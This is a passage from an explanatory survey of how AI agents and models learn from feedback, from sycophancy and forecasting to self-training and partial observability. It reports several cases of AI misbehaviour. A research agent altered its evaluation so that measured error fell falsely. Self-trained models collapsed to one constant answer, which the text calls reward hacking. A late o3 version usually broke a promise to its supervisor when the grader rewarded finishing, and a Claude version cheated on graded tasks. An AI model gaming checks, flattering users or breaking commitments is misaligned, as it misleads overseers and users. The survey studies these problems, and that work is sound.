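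The 34% figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, because it depends on the labels with a kappa of 0.24. Some revisions labeled as failures may have been good answers, in which case the judge was right to prefer them. The 55% figure for planted errors is much more reliable.

### When approval misleads

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. It makes user approval a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because a user may like a wrong answer that matches their views. It also makes corrections risky, because the agent may abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

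Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

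OpenAI saw the same problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to please. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this contributed to the problem.

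A thumbs-up is evidence that the user is pleased, which may be all there is to learn about the tone of a birthday message. After restoring a backup, the agent would do better to ask whether the recovered file opened and what the error message said. It can also test some corrections before accepting them, such as a claim that 391 is prime. But users are the authority on what they meant, such as whether they were referring to the London server or the Paris one.

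### Consistent forecasts and accurate ones

Forecasting allows a direct comparison between consistency and accuracy, since anybody can check today whether a set of forecasts is consistent, and the events later show how accurate it was. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten such checks. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a standard type of market. If the forecaster gives the event a probability p and its opposite q, the profit is

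−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The reviewer who gave the backups a 95% chance of working and a 15% chance of being broken scores 0.03. After changing the figures to 90% and 10%, the reviewer scores a perfect 0, whether or not the backups work.

The researchers tested forecasters built on models from 2024, using questions about events after the models' training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, for which lower is better. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score of 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The consistency check on an event and its opposite predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations from −0.36 to 0.67, while one on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. Part of the relationship probably reflects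 general ability, since better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to use consistency to improve a forecaster. They had it answer several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks they adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Forecasts based on knowledge of the world tend to be consistent, but adjusting forecasts for consistency doesn't add that knowledge. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks without using any information about the world.

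### Reconciling forecasts with evidence

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why inconsistent forecasts are harder to correct than to detect. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, so at least one figure must be wrong. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. De Finetti's result guarantees that the total squared error still falls, in this case from 0.040 to 0.025, but not that each forecast improves.

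Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair forecasts, using 1,587 questions released in 2026 whose outcomes they could check. GPT-5.1 made the forecasts with web search. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as whether the opposite event would happen or whether the margin of victory would be larger, and GPT-5.1 answered each separately.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency among alternatives |
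|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use a trained model that reads the evidence and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The most accurate method left some inconsistency. Removing the written reasoning from that method reduced the improvement from 9.3% to 2.7%.

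That reasoning included results from GPT-5.1's separate searches for the related questions, so the final model could use more outside evidence than any single forecast had. The final model had also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions. Averaging ten forecasts, which also combines evidence from repeated searches, gave about 70% of the improvement.

Consistency may also depend on how the questions are asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly. It looked for the main bottlenecks in models' knowledge, their access to sources and their ability to combine those sources. GPT-5.1 answered Yuan's questions one at a time, so it had no chance to compare its answers.

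### The price in the prompt

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

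Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see a recent market price or crowd forecast with each of these. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, estimates how much this helps. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on the benchmark, and one that always says 50% would score 50. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 if they had copied the price.

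The price thus contributed far more to these models' accuracy than anything they added. The price is testimony, but it combines the knowledge of many people, some of whom may have observed something relevant. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 5.7 points above the copying score, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 4.7 points above it. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the more recent price from the day forecasts were due. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than that price and none was significantly more accurate.

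AI forecasters have continued to improve, and by November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described them as equal to or better than the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It also reports that, earlier in the year, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026, and that AI then solved one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year, so the errors probably had a common cause.

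### Bets with real money

Some companies now let their forecasting agents learn from the results of real bets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that the startup FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, whenever its AI's forecast differs from the market's. Its portfolio started at $100,000 and had grown by 6% since June. A developer at another startup, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

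A trading account's balance depends on how events turn out, so an agent can't erase a loss by explaining it well. But individual results are noisy. Suppose the agent is right that events priced at 50 cents have a 60% chance of happening. It gains 10 cents per bet on average, but any one bet wins or loses 50 cents, so it would take about 100 independent bets for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. The article doesn't give the number of bets behind the 6%. The developer's fortune was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical agent would earn.

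Waiting for 100 outcomes can take months. Forecasting companies shorten the wait by giving their AI a snapshot of the information available on a past date and asking about events that have since happened. This works only if the AI has no access to later information. Yuan and colleagues restricted searches to pages published before each question's release and blocked prediction-market sites.

Outcomes also show only what followed the choice somebody made. If a company changes its backup software and failures fall, they might have fallen anyway. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload from a saved position, change in one respect and play again. Outside a game, people usually run an experiment to separate the effect of a choice from everything else.

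### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Language models can produce research ideas that experts find exciting. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas still looked good after being carried out. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea, without telling them whether it came from a human expert or from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Other experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code. The table compares their average scores out of 10 with the scores the ideas alone had received in an earlier study.

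| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower, and their scores fell significantly more. But with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, the final difference was not significant on any measure when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the early reviews overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

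Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that, if they did, the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference. Reviewers of the finished work could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative or was expensive to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that reviewers of the ideas had rarely mentioned.

Practical compromises explain a little of the decline. The researchers replaced the human rater studies that six AI ideas had called for with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. All the ideas concerned prompting language models, and the model that produced the AI ideas is now old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems or other fields.

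### Automated experiments

Having an expert spend 100 hours on each idea is too slow for an agent that can produce hundreds of ideas in an afternoon. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the experiments as well. A model proposed changes to a program that trains language models, another model call turned each proposal into code, and a computer cluster ran it. The model then received the scores and proposed more changes.

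On a mathematics task, the best method this search found raised a small model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. On that task, ideas that built on earlier results did clearly better than an equal number proposed without access to those results, so the feedback itself helped.

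The mathematics score is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the best of hundreds of attempts and to report its accuracy. A more basic problem arose during early development, when a model several times changed the program so that the network being trained had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The program ran and the measured error fell, but the network had not become better at prediction. The researchers had to rewrite the evaluation so that the network received one word at a time.

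Outsiders can find such faults only if they can inspect the experiments. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new.

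Nine of the systems could go from results to new experiments without a human. In seven, this meant only that the system reran its code and read the score. The developers of the eighth claimed a stronger check, but no outside group had confirmed it. The ninth had been validated externally, but it predated agents built on large language models. Rerunning code gives the system a new observation, the program's score on that run, but doesn't establish that the score measures what the paper claims. These counts are only a rough guide because the sample is small and the people classifying the systems agreed less about autonomy and novelty than about which files were public.

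Laboratories with robots can get evidence from physical materials, but somebody still has to interpret it. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds in 2023. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified what was in its samples, and the experiments' success depended on that identification. In another chemistry project, ChemCrow, the developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

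### Choosing a test and examining a patient

An agent also has to decide which observations to request. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), generalist physicians and a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

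*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version of the system had reached an accuracy of up to 85% on such cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* described that trial as using 304 cases and 21 doctors, and asked whether the system was good at spotting rare diseases rather than common ones. The 2026 study partly answers this question because it also included more typical emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

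These results are impressive for both choosing and interpreting tests. Choosing a good test matters as much in the backup example, where an agent that only requests directory listings will stay uncertain, however carefully it reads them.

In a simulated case, the system requests information about a patient instead of observing one, and the simulation supplies the answer. In the published cases, doctors had already examined the patient, decided which findings to record and reached a diagnosis. In a clinic, a patient may forget to mention a medicine, a laboratory may mix up two samples, or a physician may notice a limp that nobody thought to ask about. The physicians in the simulation had no chance to notice such signs, so the gap between 83% and 36% may be different in a real consulting room. Measuring it there would require a trial with actual patients, followed for long enough to find out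 what was wrong with them.

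## Training on agreement and training on outside results

An agent normally keeps feedback, such as a failed restore or a user's objection, only until the session ends. Training makes feedback last by changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and a program adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. The model's learning therefore depends on how the reward is determined.

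| Signal | How a program computes it | What it depends on besides the questions and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if an answer matches the model's most common answer, otherwise 0 | Nothing |
| Confidence | Higher the more the model concentrates its probability on a few answers | Nothing |
| Mutual predictability | How well the model can predict each of its labels from the others | Nothing |
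| Known answer | 1 if the answer matches the key | The people who wrote the key |
| Test | 1 if the program passes | The test and the machine that ran it |
| Event | The accuracy of a forecast, once the outcome is known | What happened |

The first three are internal rewards and the last three are outside rewards. Training on an internal reward is a closed loop that changes the weights. It can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it cannot add evidence about the world.

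### Training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. For each question, their program does the following:

1. It samples 64 responses from the model and extracts the final answers.
2. It takes the most common answer as the label.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
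4. It updates the weights using 32 of the responses.

The program goes through the questions 10 to 80 times, depending on the benchmark, and holds a new vote each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The first three benchmarks cover competition mathematics and the fourth covers graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
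| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The trained models did more than reproduce their original votes. On AMC, the single answers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters became over 20 points more accurate than its initial majority vote, because the votes improved along with the model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on others. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as when it was trained with the real answers.

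Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 32.5% of the second-hardest group, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624. A model that learned to stop and state its answer would score much better even if its reasoning stayed the same.

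Zuo and colleagues also found that the rewards were more accurate than the labels. On AIME, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of the questions at first, but 92% of the rewards were right. When the label was wrong, only wrong answers that matched it earned a reward, but the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match it and correctly received 0. However, only about 13% of the model's answers were right, so a grader that gave every answer 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing.

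### A question at 60% and a question at 40%

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. It gets Question A right 60% of the time and Question B right 40% of the time. Assume that it answers each question enough times for its more common answer always to win the vote, and that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. The table shows the chance of a right answer.

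| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, majority reward | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Question B, majority reward | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Question A, known answer | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Question B, known answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 99.9% |

With the majority reward, the model becomes almost perfectly consistent on both questions, but its average accuracy stays at 50%. The votes split 60 to 40 on both questions, so we can't tell from them which one the majority gets right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that under this kind of reward, the probability of the most likely answer tends to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

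Majority training can still be useful if most questions resemble A. With nine questions like A for every one like B, average accuracy would rise from 58% to about 90%. Most questions probably did resemble A in much of the mathematics that Zuo and colleagues used.

The right answer can also win with less than half of the votes if the errors are spread over several answers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. With 40% of the votes, it would beat three wrong answers with 20% each. Voting fails on question B because all the errors fall on the same answer.

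Some later methods try to keep unreliable votes out of training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if it meets strict consensus criteria, which should help when votes are scattered. It would not help agents that all rely on the same outdated manual, since they would be nearly unanimous. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with a tool, so a wrong answer can be rejected even if it is popular.

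### Agreement without accuracy

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same majority reward on larger sets of problems and tested the model on separate competitions. The model's peak score was about twice its score before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched the score from training with the correct answers.

On the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. When the reward was based on the correct answers, accuracy kept improving gradually.

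*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose was needed, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its responses agreed, so each earned the full reward.

Here, the model found an answer that it could give to every question without solving any of them, whereas training on Question B only strengthens the answer that was already most likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Giving the same answer every time is an optimal strategy under a majority reward, so longer training gives the model more chance to find it.

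The size of the training sets may explain why Zuo and colleagues did not see such a collapse in their main results. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer, and its accuracy remained high. They suggest that once all the responses to each problem in a small set agree, there are no differences in reward left to learn from. A large set keeps supplying new problems on which the responses disagree, and this favours a shortcut that works for every problem.

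Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first held back 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. This kept most of the gain but required a small outside signal. The second took all the votes from the original model before training began, so that the model could not change the labels by changing its answers. Training was stable and the results were similar, but labels that were wrong at the start stayed wrong. The last trained the model only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse even when those problems were chosen by how strongly the model agreed with itself, without any correct answers.

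Later methods compare answers to related versions of a question, or take labels from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. According to the August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, these safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

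### Bringing out what a model already knows

The best evidence for internal signals comes from a method that makes much fuller use of the model than a vote does. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization. It labels a set of examples, such as claims that may be true or false, by searching for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

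U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability the model assigns to that label, I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. It can also revise earlier labels. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

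One illustration uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, but four sets of labels meet that requirement, so logic alone cannot select one. For a model that has learned what people mean by "harmless", the most predictable set is the one that favours honesty and correct code.

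The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark's answer key.

| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from people or the key |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling truths from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

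On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been unreliable. During its initial training, the model had learned patterns that the annotators missed.

Wen and colleagues also made a set of labels that were as accurate as the ones their search found, but with the errors placed at random. Models did clearly worse with these labels. This suggests that the search recovers a concept the model already has, including its mistakes, and that labels based on a consistent concept are easier to learn from than labels with random errors.

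A larger test compared two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One was trained with rewards derived from the search, and the other with rewards derived from human labels of the same quality as those Anthropic uses for its products. The two scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained on search-derived rewards did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the comparison depends on how accurate its scores are.

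The researchers looked for where the method fails by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked which was better. The labels from the search were no more accurate than chance. The model could easily have recognized the word, but nothing it had learned about good poems indicated that this person cared about the sun.

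Qiu and colleagues attribute the success of such methods to the model's pretraining, so they describe the whole process as semi-supervised. People have already supplied a great deal of information about truth and harmlessness in the text that models learn from, even if nobody labels the examples in the final step. But nobody has written down this person's taste in poems, so more searching would not reveal it, though a few labelled pairs might.

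### Training on generated text

Developers also train models to imitate text that other models have written. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when this text replaces human writing over successive generations, a process they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

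Rare information disappears first. Suppose that 1% of documents mention an unusual fact, and that each generation of models learns from 100 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, later generations have no source for the fact. The text also becomes less varied, as do the answers of a model that retrieves its own articles.

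The experiment describes a pipeline that throws away most or all of its human text, and developers need not do that. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse did not occur when each generation's text was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Accumulating it multiplies the first generation's error by

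1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

after n generations. This never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its original size with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

Keeping the original data preserves old evidence, while a verifier can improve the generated data by filtering out mistakes. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted solutions are right. If a new model trained on them is also right 75% of the time, filtering its solutions the same way produces a set that is 90% right. Each round triples the odds that a solution is right, because the verifier accepts right solutions three times as often as wrong ones. A verifier that accepted both equally often would leave the share of right solutions unchanged, and one that accepted convincing mistakes more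 often than right solutions would make the model worse.

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in work published in 2025. They found that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse when selecting examples for a mathematical calculation and for news summaries, though the verifiers had to favour correct examples. Shafayat and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far the research on model collapse applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than simply copying its earlier text.

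### Learning from the grader

An outside reward makes some of these failures impossible. A model that answers 0 to every problem gets no reward when it is graded against a correct answer key. But the model still learns only from the reward. If the company trains its agents on the practice server, which has the old encryption key, no reward will depend on the current key.

Training on an accurate outside reward can still produce narrower behavior than its designers wanted. Si and colleagues tested a model's research ideas in automated experiments and also used the scores as training rewards. The average score rose, but the best score did not. The model shifted toward simple ideas that reliably ran, and late in training 119 of 128 proposals were versions of the same two ideas.

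A model may also learn to think about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to do what its developers intend.

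The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never how a model had acted. The measure is

(rate of the first style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the users prefer it).

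A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The test needs an opposing preference because, in early trials with only one preference, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model trying to help users might therefore have followed the grader because it assumed the users agreed.

To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly toward the grader, perhaps because that version's training had been the least successful.

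They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the increase arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

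Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always had the opposite preference. The late version looks far more honest than the early one in the right-hand column, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, because the late version's honesty depended on what it predicted would earn a reward.

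The results come from a single company's training run and from versions that the public never used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate them with Olmo 3, an open model whose versions from before and after this type of training are published, and did not find the effect. This suggests that training on outside rewards does not always have this effect, but one attempt on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

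Experiments at Anthropic suggest that such habits can also be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. The researchers could make it misbehave on those tests too by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

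### Why varied training might encourage reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how training spreads a trait with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let z be 1 for responses that have the trait and 0 for the others, and let w be the weight that training gives each response. The change in the trait's frequency is

Cov(w, z) / E[w] + E[w Δz] / E[w].

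The first term shows how strongly the trait goes together with reward. The second covers changes in the trait within a given response, and is zero for a trait of the written text, which stays the same. Say 10% of responses reason about the grader and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training weights responses by their success, the trait's share rises to

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45) ≈ 15%.

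A behavior that goes together with success can spread during training, even if nobody meant to reward it. One paper tracked features in a model over 20 training steps and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, though not always with the size of the change.

Variety in training environments matters because some strategies work in only one environment. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick specific to one environment gets only ten rounds of reinforcement, while a strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000. *Physics of RL* therefore hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy mathematical model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

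Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them with measurements.

Doing the task as intended also works across environments, provided that their graders are accurate. Variety should therefore help it against narrow tricks just as it helps reward-seeking, so the argument about variety alone doesn't show which of the two general strategies training will favour. Adding environments with accurate graders would favour neither, since both strategies earn full marks there, while adding environments with faulty graders would favour reward-seeking.

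## What deployed agents usually do not observe

A model can learn during training how to restore files, but not whether someone changed an encryption key after training ended. The agent has to observe such facts while it works, and often no action it is permitted to take would reveal them.

### When two worlds look the same

A partially observable Markov decision process describes this situation. At each step, the world is in a state s that the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability Ω(o | s′, a). The search process that Kausik and colleagues describe is a special case in which the world stays the same while the agent explores it.

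An ideal agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every state. After each observation, its new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts where the world has moved, and Ω then favours the states in which the observation was likely.

Now compare world W, where the backups work, with world B, where somebody changed the key. Let h be the whole history of actions and observations. By Bayes' rule,

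P(W | h) / P(B | h) = [P(W) / P(B)] × [P(h | W) / P(h | B)].

The agent chooses each action from the history alone, so its choices contribute the same factor to the probability of h in both worlds, and that factor cancels. If every permitted action also gives the same observations with the same probabilities in both worlds, the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however well the agent reasons. In that case, a channel is missing. For example, an agent that may only read the manual and list the backup directory has no channel to the key, but permission to restore one file would create a channel.

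*Epistemic Memory* (2025) groups hypotheses that an agent cannot tell apart with its current sensing, and notes that the groups change when the sensing does. For example, a directory listing shows whether a backup exists, but only a restore can distinguish an unreadable backup from a working one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that if the permitted look-ups give the same results in two worlds, any agent must act equally often in both before it asks the user a question. If the results are only similar, the two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of results. Suppose half of all broken backups leave a visible gap in the directory listing and working ones never do. The distance is then 0.5, so an agent that relies on the listing and approves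 every working backup must also approve at least half of the broken ones.

They also ran experiments with 16 kinds of request, such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". When two reservations matched, the agent could not know which one the user meant, so acting was always a mistake. The table shows how often agents acted anyway. The newer models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

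| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search silently left out the second record, even the newest models acted about as often as when only one record existed. The agents could not detect the omission from the tool's description, which was the same as for a complete search.

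The note made the newer models cautious, but they then acted in fewer than 15% of runs even when only one record existed. The note was the same whether there was one record or two, so the models could not use it to tell the two cases apart. With a count or a full list, they could act when there was one record and stop when there were two.

### Channels that an agent leaves unused

An agent may also have a channel and never use it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) shows that two models of the world can predict the same observations under one way of behaving but different observations under another. As long as the agent keeps to the first, no amount of data will change the odds between the two models. An agent that may restore a file but always reads the manual knows as little about the key as an agent without permission to restore it. Giving it another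 tool would not help, because it needs to behave differently.

A plan can fail without any visible error in the session. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes plans in which every tool call returns a valid response, but none of the responses provides evidence for the goal. The proposed method favors plans whose scores stay stable across the viewpoints of agents with different information. Combined with a memory of past misjudgments, it raised success by an average of 9.75% on six benchmarks. However, each agent estimates the others' scores from its own memory and a description of their roles, so the scores are not fully independent. For example, if no agent had thought of testing a restore, the plan to read the manual could score well from every viewpoint.

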